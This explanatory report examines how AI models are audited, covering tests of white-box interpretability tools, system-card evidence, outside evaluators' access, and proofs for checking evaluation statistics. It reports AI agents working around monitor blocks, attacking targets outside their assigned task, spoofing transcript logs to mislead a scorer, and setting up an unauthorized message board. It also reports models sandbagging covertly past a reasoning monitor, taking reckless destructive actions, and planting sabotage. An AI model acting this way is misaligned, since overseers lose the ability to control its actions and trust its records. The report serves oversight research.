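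Anthropic tested its own audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). These models were easier to audit than AuditBench's in one respect, because they were not trained to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Auditing can still miss real faults. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

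## Does internal access add anything to the same recorded pairs?

The tools in AuditBench differed in the inputs they used and in their access to the model's internals. To isolate what that access adds, researchers have to give two auditors the same recorded pairs and give only one internal readings.

Even this comparison can mislead if the model would reveal its behaviour when asked. Suppose an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder to discover that the coding assistant plants flaws whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. If the assistant would have admitted this when asked, her success doesn't show that she needed the autoencoder. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. Elicitation means using well-chosen inputs to get a model to show or state a behaviour. In a post introducing *Pando*, the team complained that many existing test models give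 the answer away when simply asked. Two of the three kinds of model that Cywiński and colleagues trained usually gave it away under prefilling.

### How Pando controls what the model reveals

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with about 2 billion weights. Each version answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Ten fields describe each case. For a car, five fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price.

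Each model learned a randomly generated decision tree from 100,000 examples. Each tree used one to four of the ten fields. A two-field rule might be to buy a used car if it costs less than $30,000 and a new one if it costs more than $60,000. The team kept only models that followed their rules in more than 95% of new cases.

They also controlled what a model learned to write about its reasons:

- With no explanation, it learned only to answer yes or no.
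- With faithful explanations, it learned to add the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- With misleading explanations, it learned to add a reason from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one.

An agent then tries to work out each model's rule. It receives ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers and, in most configurations, the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers to those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

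One of the tools is asking the model for its reasons. The team prefills the reply with the model's own answer and the word "because", and the model then generates the next ten tokens.

### How much could internal readings add?

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on the gain from a white-box tool:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

- D is the set of recorded pairs.
- V is the explanation the model gave.
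- W is the white-box tool's output.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it.
- Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the listed information and X.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces, on average, the remaining uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

The unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats. If the tool provides 0.02 nats, the limit is √(½ × 0.02) = √0.01 = 0.1, so the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 75% to 85%. If the tool provides no information about Y beyond what D, V and X already contain, it can't raise the best possible accuracy.

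The proof limits how far W can move a prediction. Suppose the pairs and the explanation make "yes" 60% likely for some input, and the tool's output moves this to 80% or 40% with equal probability. Without the tool, the best guess is "yes", which is right 60% of the time. With the tool, the best guess is right 80% of the time in the first case and, by switching to "no", 60% of the time in the second, for an average of 70%. The gain of 10 points is smaller than the average change in probability, which is 20 points. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that average change using the amount of information the tool provides. Here that is about 0.086 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to about 21 points, roughly twice the actual gain.

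The bound concerns ideal predictors, which draw every possible conclusion from what they have. Zhong and colleagues infer from it that any improvement must come from information that the pairs and the explanation lack, but this doesn't follow for GPT-5.1. Suppose a program fits decision trees to the ten pairs and passes its best tree to GPT-5.1 as W. The program has used only D, so the mutual information is zero and an ideal predictor gains nothing. GPT-5.1 could still gain a lot, because the program has done reasoning that GPT-5.1 might have done badly. GPT-5.1 could also fail to use new information in a tool's output.

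### What did the tools add?

The table shows average accuracy for each kind of explanation, with 240 models in each column. Most figures have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at 90% confidence.

| What the agent had | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Pairs and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Pairs and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
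| Pairs and gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Pairs and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Pairs and sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Pairs and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the gradient methods helped consistently. Relevance patching added between 3.7 and 6.4 points, while ordinary gradient attribution added just under 3. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing never beat the pairs alone by more than half a point and often did slightly worse. Poorly chosen versions of these tools probably don't explain the weak results, since the team tried 18 agents in all and reported the best from each family.

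Asking the model for explanations was the best method when the explanations were faithful, but it was worse than not asking when they were misleading. Agents that asked a misleading model put a given decoy field into their rule 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model's explanations are faithful, which gives relevance patching an advantage, because its accuracy was nearly the same in all three setups.

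No agent in this comparison received both the model's reasons and a white-box reading, so the faithful column only compares the two sources with each other. It doesn't show what internal readings would add for an auditor who already has an honest explanation.

Relevance patching's lead also depended on the number of pairs. With three pairs, it scored about 10 points higher than the pairs alone when explanations were absent or misleading. The gap narrowed as the number of pairs rose towards 50, the most tested. So internal access helps most when an auditor can make only a few queries.

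Relevance patching helped the agents name the fields in a rule much more than it helped them predict answers. Zhong and colleagues scored each agent's list of fields with F1, which penalises both wrong fields and missing ones. For four-field rules without explanations, the F1 score was 56.7% with relevance patching and 34.0% with the pairs alone. Prediction accuracy on the same models was 60.8% with patching and 57.2% with the pairs alone. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, several with their own numerical thresholds, and an agent can identify the right fields without knowing those thresholds.

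### Why did only the gradient methods help?

Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car models and turned each tool's output into an importance score for each of the five two-valued fields. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field it was, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it, which is the only one of the three that helps to find the rule.

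| Tool | Which field | Added by its value | Added by its being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the distinctive features mostly reflected what the input was about. A feature for BMWs is active whenever the car is a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the model's answer. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if the input changed, which is much closer to what the agent needs to know.

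A check on all ten fields gave a similar result. About 90% of the time, relevance patching gave a typical field a higher score in a model that used it than in one that didn't. Gradient attribution did so about 85% of the time. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoders did no better than chance.

This analysis doesn't show that the activations lack the information. The autoencoder scores depend on whether a feature's written label mentions the field, and many labels don't. For one used car, the features with the largest gradients in the last layer had labels about artistic expression and legal standards. Circuit tracing had a similar problem. Its graphs were so large that the team had to filter and cut them to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read them. Better labels or summaries might make either tool more useful.

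### Could better reasoning from the pairs do as well?

Zhong and colleagues also tested a program called tree voting, which uses neither a language model nor any internal readings. It works as follows:

1. Generate 200,000 random decision trees that test one to four fields.
2. Discard every tree that disagrees with any of the ten recorded pairs. Each pair removes roughly half, so about 200 should survive.
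3. For each new input, predict the answer that most of the surviving trees give.

The surviving trees are a sample of the small decision trees consistent with the recorded pairs. Tree voting scored 77.1% in the group without explanations, 76.3% in the group with faithful ones and 78.5% in the group with misleading ones. Tree voting doesn't use the explanations, so the differences come from the particular rules and pairs in each group.

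| | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of relevance patching over GPT-5.1 with pairs only | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Lead of relevance patching over tree voting | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

Tree voting thus achieves about half of the white-box gain in the first two setups and nearly all of it in the third. GPT-5.1 evidently wasn't using all the information in the ten pairs, and part of the apparent value of internal access may come from making up for this.

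Tree voting has an unfair advantage, though, because it is given the rule's form, a small decision tree. GPT-5.1 was told only to look for a concise rule, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know the rule's form either. An agent given both this information and relevance patching might beat tree voting by more than the table suggests. Relevance patching was also better at identifying the right fields in every setup, including the misleading one, where its F1 was 75.6% compared with 70.7%. So the gradients probably contain information that the ten pairs don't, but the accuracy figures alone overstate how much.

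An automated search for a better agent gives more evidence that reasoning was a bottleneck. The team had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try 78 variants over about 25 hours. The first variant to beat relevance patching on the development models added a program that tried simple rules on the ten pairs and listed those that fitted best. Later variants prompted GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. The final agent scored 82.7% on the car models, 2 points more than relevance patching, and gained about a point on the other two kinds of question. More than 45 other attempts, including ones with sparse autoencoders and attention weights, did not help.

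### What if the auditor chooses her own inputs?

Random pairs are a weak form of black-box access. Suppose a model buys a car if and only if it is used. An auditor could take one used car that the model accepts and change one field at a time. The answer would flip only when she changed the condition, so she would need at most ten more queries to identify the field. For one car given to a model with this rule, relevance patching scored the condition highest, at 7.85, but the price was close behind at 6.82.

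Pando rules out such queries. When Claude Code proposed changing the field values during the automated search, the team told it that this would break the rules. The team names adaptive querying as a next step. Rules with several fields would take more queries, because a field may matter only when another has a certain value. Still, an auditor who can choose her inputs could learn from the outputs much of what the gradients show, so Pando probably overstates what internal access would add for her.

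A newer experiment, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), lets the auditor choose the inputs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, queries medical prediction models and gets back their log-odds, a numerical form of the predicted probability. In a secondary test, it also receives the weights of two neural networks, neither of which has a planted flaw. That test can show whether reading the weights changes the number of false alarms, but not whether it helps the auditor find a flaw.

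Other aspects of Pando make the auditor's task easier than in a real audit. The model is small, the input names all ten fields, and the output is a single word. Gradient methods need a particular output to explain, and "yes minus no" is an obvious choice here. For a long reply or a series of actions, the auditor would have to decide which part to explain. Zhong and colleagues argue that the failure of most white-box tools is more worrying because the conditions are so favourable. That argument is reasonable for field-based rules, but a sparse autoencoder might do better with a behaviour that corresponds to one of its features.

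The size of the gain is also uncertain within Pando. The main models saw about 1,000 wordings in training and a new one in the test. When the team trained and tested car models on a single wording, relevance patching's lead over the pairs alone fell from 6.3 to 2.2 points without explanations, and from 5.0 to 1.1 points with misleading ones.

### Do the results hold up in later tests?

Zhong and colleagues have released the code and more than 1,000 test models, so anyone can repeat the experiment. Wang and colleagues repeated it with 80 of the car models that give no explanations. They were studying how training affects what the tools recover, not which tool is best, but they found several problems that affect the original results.

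Many rules are simpler than they look. Zhong and colleagues intended a tree of depth three to depend on exactly three fields. But the outcomes at the ends of the branches are partly random, and if both outcomes after a test are the same, that test makes no difference. Wang and colleagues examined 20 rules with two fields and 20 with three, and found that 10 of the two-field rules and 2 of the three-field rules depended on only one field. This makes the deeper rules easier than their depth suggests, although it does so for every tool.

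Single runs were also unreliable. When Wang and colleagues ran the agent with relevance patching five times on the same three-field model, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it gave a substantially different rule on nearly every run. Averaging over 240 models smooths out this variation, but an auditor examining one model shouldn't trust a single run.

The training had also damaged the models. As mentioned earlier, they had learned to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reasons partly because they had lost the ability to do so. Wang and colleagues taught the same rules to new copies with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in four measures of this damage explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's accuracy changed, beyond the effect of tree depth. The damage may therefore partly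 explain why the logit lens did poorly in Pando, though this correlation doesn't show that it would beat the pairs alone on less damaged models.

The closest test on behaviours that nobody planted is even less favourable to white-box tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising replies in real user conversations and tested what caused them. For example, when asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the two parameters to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

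They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had optimised the prompts and settings overnight.

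The reason resembles what Zhong and colleagues found. The tools' outputs usually included both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. The natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Some outputs helped the predictor, but others led it to wrong predictions, and the two effects cancelled out.

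A problem similar to the elicitation confounder affects tests of tools that turn activations into words. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that such tools can succeed on existing benchmarks without any access to the studied model's internals, because the input alone is enough to get the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every predictor the full conversation. But they didn't test gradient methods, so we can't tell from their result whether the gain from relevance patching extends to behaviours that arise naturally.

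## How are released frontier models audited, and who can check the record?

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports the tests they ran and what they concluded. The evidence can come from the model's actions, its reasoning text, or its activations. Outsiders can rarely check the results, so it helps to know which kind of evidence each conclusion depends on.

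### What do the system cards rely on?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model failed four of the alignment tests.

| Failure | Evidence | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or working around a command that a monitor has blocked | Actions | 0% | 5% |
| Working around a warning or access error | Actions | 19% | 64% |
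| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned hacking task | Actions | 0% | 55.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Reasoning text | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Anyone with the transcripts could check the first three results by repeating the count. OpenAI cautions that these results cover only particular ways of ignoring a restriction, so a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would follow every restriction in other situations.

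For the fourth test, OpenAI took stored conversations from 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, removed the final turn, and had each model write it again while a language model simulated the tools. A judge compared each simulated version with the original and mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73.

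OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this test from the reasoning text, and Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and less revealing than Sol's. Astra can also control its reasoning better. When OpenAI set rules for the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from reasoning that reveals less.

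Capability results have a similar weakness, because a model can do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can do this, but not whether it tends to.

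OpenAI mentions in the card that it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative. Anthropic already uses evidence from model internals in its cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders as part of its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The actions are visible in the outputs, but the claim about awareness depends on the internals. Awareness matters because a model that misunderstands its permissions may need a different fix from one that knowingly exceeds them.

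Some conclusions also depend on earlier audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites the company's earlier rating of Claude Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. If Anthropic rated Fable 5's risk too low, its conclusion about Opus 5 repeats the mistake. Less than six weeks later, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

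*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also points out that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they judged. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to OpenAI's card, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the simulated conversations looked real. If the stored replies are available, adding a grader from another developer would be an easy check.

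### What could METR learn from stored transcripts?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records they used:

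- more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning

The researchers could also run experiments, and spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

These records were enough to reconstruct much of what happened. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The records also suggest that the agents attacked to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A list of their commands might have looked much the same in either case.

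The agents had also tampered with the record. They wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. An auditor who relies on a log therefore needs to know whether the model could write to it.

There was also so much data that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small fraction of the communication from the agents under study was missing. The researchers first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of those agents' projects, and learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, which OpenAI had arranged to give them a fuller set of transcripts. The report can't establish how the behaviour arose, because earlier incidents during training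 were outside its scope.

OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it drafted the report partly with the aim of keeping companies willing to invite outsiders, though it stands by its findings. On the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outsiders to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US transport safety board gets.

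METR says investigators need much more to find the cause of such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of what this includes, such as running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Removing parts of the training data and retraining, to see whether the behaviour changes, would also help. Most of this goes beyond the model, so even full access to its weights and activations would not be enough.

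### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Their premise is that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss jailbreaks and backdoors that ordinary tests don't trigger. The limits on what a record with no failures can show support this premise.

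They add that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions, whereas understanding the model's computation could provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to that claim. They are right about queries, but their claim about internals is harder to support. A classifier can fail because it looks in the wrong layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who reads every weight.

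Recorded outputs can also mislead. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, and language models often explain their own decisions incorrectly. A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a service separately. If the service refuses a request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request before it reached the model, so she doesn't know whether the model would refuse if an attacker got past the filter.

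Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods find more problems than black-box methods. Auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, attack the activations directly, and fine-tune the model, which can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training has suppressed. Their argument is stronger for attacks and fine-tuning than for interpretability, where AuditBench and Pando found mixed results.

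Casper and colleagues conclude that audits need more access when more scrutiny is required, and that auditors should always state what access they had. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating false trust. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses that black-box access carries fewer risks and works with any model design, but recommends it only as a minimum, so the two papers are compatible.

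### Can developers give access safely?

Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights, which would expose trade secrets and could let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards:

- **A remote interface.** The auditor sends analysis programs, which run on the developer's servers and return results but never the weights. She can first develop the programs on a mock model to which she has full access.
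- **A secure room at the developer's site.** The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal duties.** Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

A remote interface has to control more than the weights, because although sharing a small part of them is probably harmless, sharing certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also point out that competitors regularly try to hire a developer's employees, so employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are.

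On-site work is expensive, but access can also save money. Setting up fine-tuning can take weeks or months of testing, and an auditor who gets the developer's own code can skip much of that. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google argued against access, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They concede that interpretability tools are still imperfect, but say outside researchers can't improve them without access. That is a good reason to give researchers access, but a weaker reason to rely on the tools in audits now.

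METR's visits to OpenAI show that on-site work is practical, at least for transcripts.

### What access do outside evaluators have in late 2026?

Evaluators mostly work on terms that the developers set. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires third-party evaluation, and the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use it. Some narrower requirements exist. Casper and colleagues mention that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

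Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with Astra but got four, so it tested less than planned. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

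OpenAI's card shows how such limits affect the findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

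The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the public interface sometimes left out summaries of Astra's reasoning. In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. These gaps alone could lead an outside auditor to undercount reasoning that mentions a forbidden target.

In mid-September, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in something similar. Such evaluators could presumably see documents and logs that outsiders can't, but Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The two companies didn't address this conflict of interest in their press releases.

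Developers also hold a growing record of real use. In its *Safety overview*, OpenAI says it now monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model can call tools. These logs would be useful to an outside evaluator.

### Checking a statistic without repeating the audit

An evaluator with four days can't grade ten thousand replies by hand, but she may be able to check the grades of a developer who has. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to do this with an interactive proof, in which someone with few resources questions a stronger party she doesn't trust and is likely to catch a substantially false claim.

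Suppose a developer claims that 3% of a coding assistant's replies contain a security flaw. The auditor chooses two limits. A claim should pass if it is within ε_c of the true rate and fail if it is off by more than ε_f. The gap between them is

g = ε_f − ε_c

If she accepts errors up to 0.5 percentage points and wants to reject errors above 1.5, then g = 0.01. The simplest version works as follows:

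1. The auditor collects a number of prompts of order 1/g², here about 10,000, and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a verdict for each, flawed or not.
3. She checks that the share of flawed replies is close to the claimed 3%.
4. She picks a number of prompts of order 1/g, here about 100, at random, evaluates the model on them herself and compares the verdicts.

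"Of order" leaves out constants, which depend on how often she is willing to reach the wrong conclusion. The first number has to be large because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts.

The second can be much smaller because a false total requires many false verdicts. If 400 of the 10,000 replies are flawed and the developer reports 300, at least 100 verdicts are false. Each random check has a 1% chance of finding a false verdict, so 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. A developer who exploits the tolerance and reports 350 has to falsify only 50 verdicts, so a 95% chance of detection would take about 600 checks.

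The number of prompts the auditor must collect depends on their source. The table gives rough numbers for g = 0.01, again without constants.

| | Prompts from real users | Prompts from a public generator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the auditor obtains | 10,000 | 100 |
| Replies the auditor evaluates | 100 | 100 |
| Replies the developer evaluates | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A generator is a program that turns random numbers into test prompts. An auditor who uses one can specify 10,000 prompts with a short seed and generate only those she checks. With real prompts, she has to collect about 10,000, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can substantially reduce this number unless the rate she is measuring is close to 0 or 1. If the seed comes from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model, the developer evaluates the model on the prompts once and any number of auditors can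 check the result.

The same method works for any average of yes-or-no verdicts, including accuracy and the rate of harmful replies. Comparing approval rates between two groups takes four such averages. For a behaviour that should never occur, the proof saves little, since an auditor without it needs only about 3/g clean pairs.

### When the graders disagree

The auditor and the developer may judge the same reply differently, particularly when people decide what counts as harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow them to disagree completely on a share ρ of the inputs and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ, and the effective gap shrinks to

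η = g − 2κ

The developer now needs evaluations of order 1/η² and the auditor of order g/η². If they disagree on 0.2% of replies, η is 0.006, and the number of evaluations rises from 10,000 to about 28,000 for the developer and from 100 to about 280 for the auditor. If they disagree on 0.5%, η is zero and the protocol guarantees nothing. With 5% disagreement, g would have to be more than 10 percentage points for the protocol to guarantee anything. The method is therefore much better suited to tests with clear answers than to judgements about harm.

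The proof also doesn't show that the test was good. If the generator never mentions the company whose name triggers the coding assistant to plant flaws, the developer can honestly prove the 3% figure while the flaws stay hidden. The results apply to real users only if their prompts are similar enough to the generated ones, which the protocol doesn't check. The protocol also assumes that the developer can't change the model after seeing the prompts, so the auditor needs a separate proof of which weights ran.

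### A record that someone else can replay

Another party can repeat these checks later only if the auditor has stored enough. For the coding assistant, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it lets someone else do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3% of replies contain a security flaw, with the two limits above | See whether the test matches the claim |
| Model | Hash of the weights, published on 25 August | Confirm that the developer chose the model before the prompts existed |
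| Prompts | Generator version 2, with a seed from the lottery draw of 1 September | Recreate all 10,000 prompts |
| Conditions | System prompt, filters, tools, temperature, and a random seed for each reply | Run the model in the same way |
| Replies | Full text, tool calls and their results, token probabilities; reasoning marked as raw, summarised or missing | Grade the replies again |
| Verdicts | Grading instructions, the grader's version and every verdict | Recount the 3% and measure disagreement |
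| Internal readings, if any | Tool, layer and tokens, with outputs before and after any change | Repeat the reading, given white-box access |
| Gaps | Failed runs and removed passages, with who removed them and why | Work out how far the gaps could change the result |

The second party recreates the prompts, recounts the verdicts and picks a few hundred prompt-reply pairs at random. She regrades the stored replies and runs the same prompts on the model again. If her verdicts on the stored replies differ from the recorded ones, the grading is in doubt. If the new replies differ from the stored ones by more than rounding would explain, the model or its settings may have changed.

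The protocol needs the random seeds because it assumes each input has one fixed verdict. Suppose every prompt has a 3% chance of producing a flawed reply. Two honest runs with different seeds would disagree on about 6% of the prompts, far too many for a gap of 1 percentage point. Treating the prompt and its seed together as the input solves this, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

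Missing runs can matter just as much. If 200 of the 10,000 runs failed and 3% of the rest were flawed, the flaw rate for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 2.9% to 4.9%. An auditor who drops the failures without disclosing them can't justify reporting 3% plus or minus half a point.

Recording each test's version number and settings is also useful, because without them a later auditor could mistake a corrected score for a change in the model. In September, for example, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's published health scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation, and revised several alignment tests the same day.

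For a model that uses tools, the log has to come from software that the model can't alter, or it could contain spoofed commands like those METR found. The auditor can publish a hash of the finished record so that others can detect later changes. She may have to keep some replies private, such as those that contain working attack code, but she can still give them to a second auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
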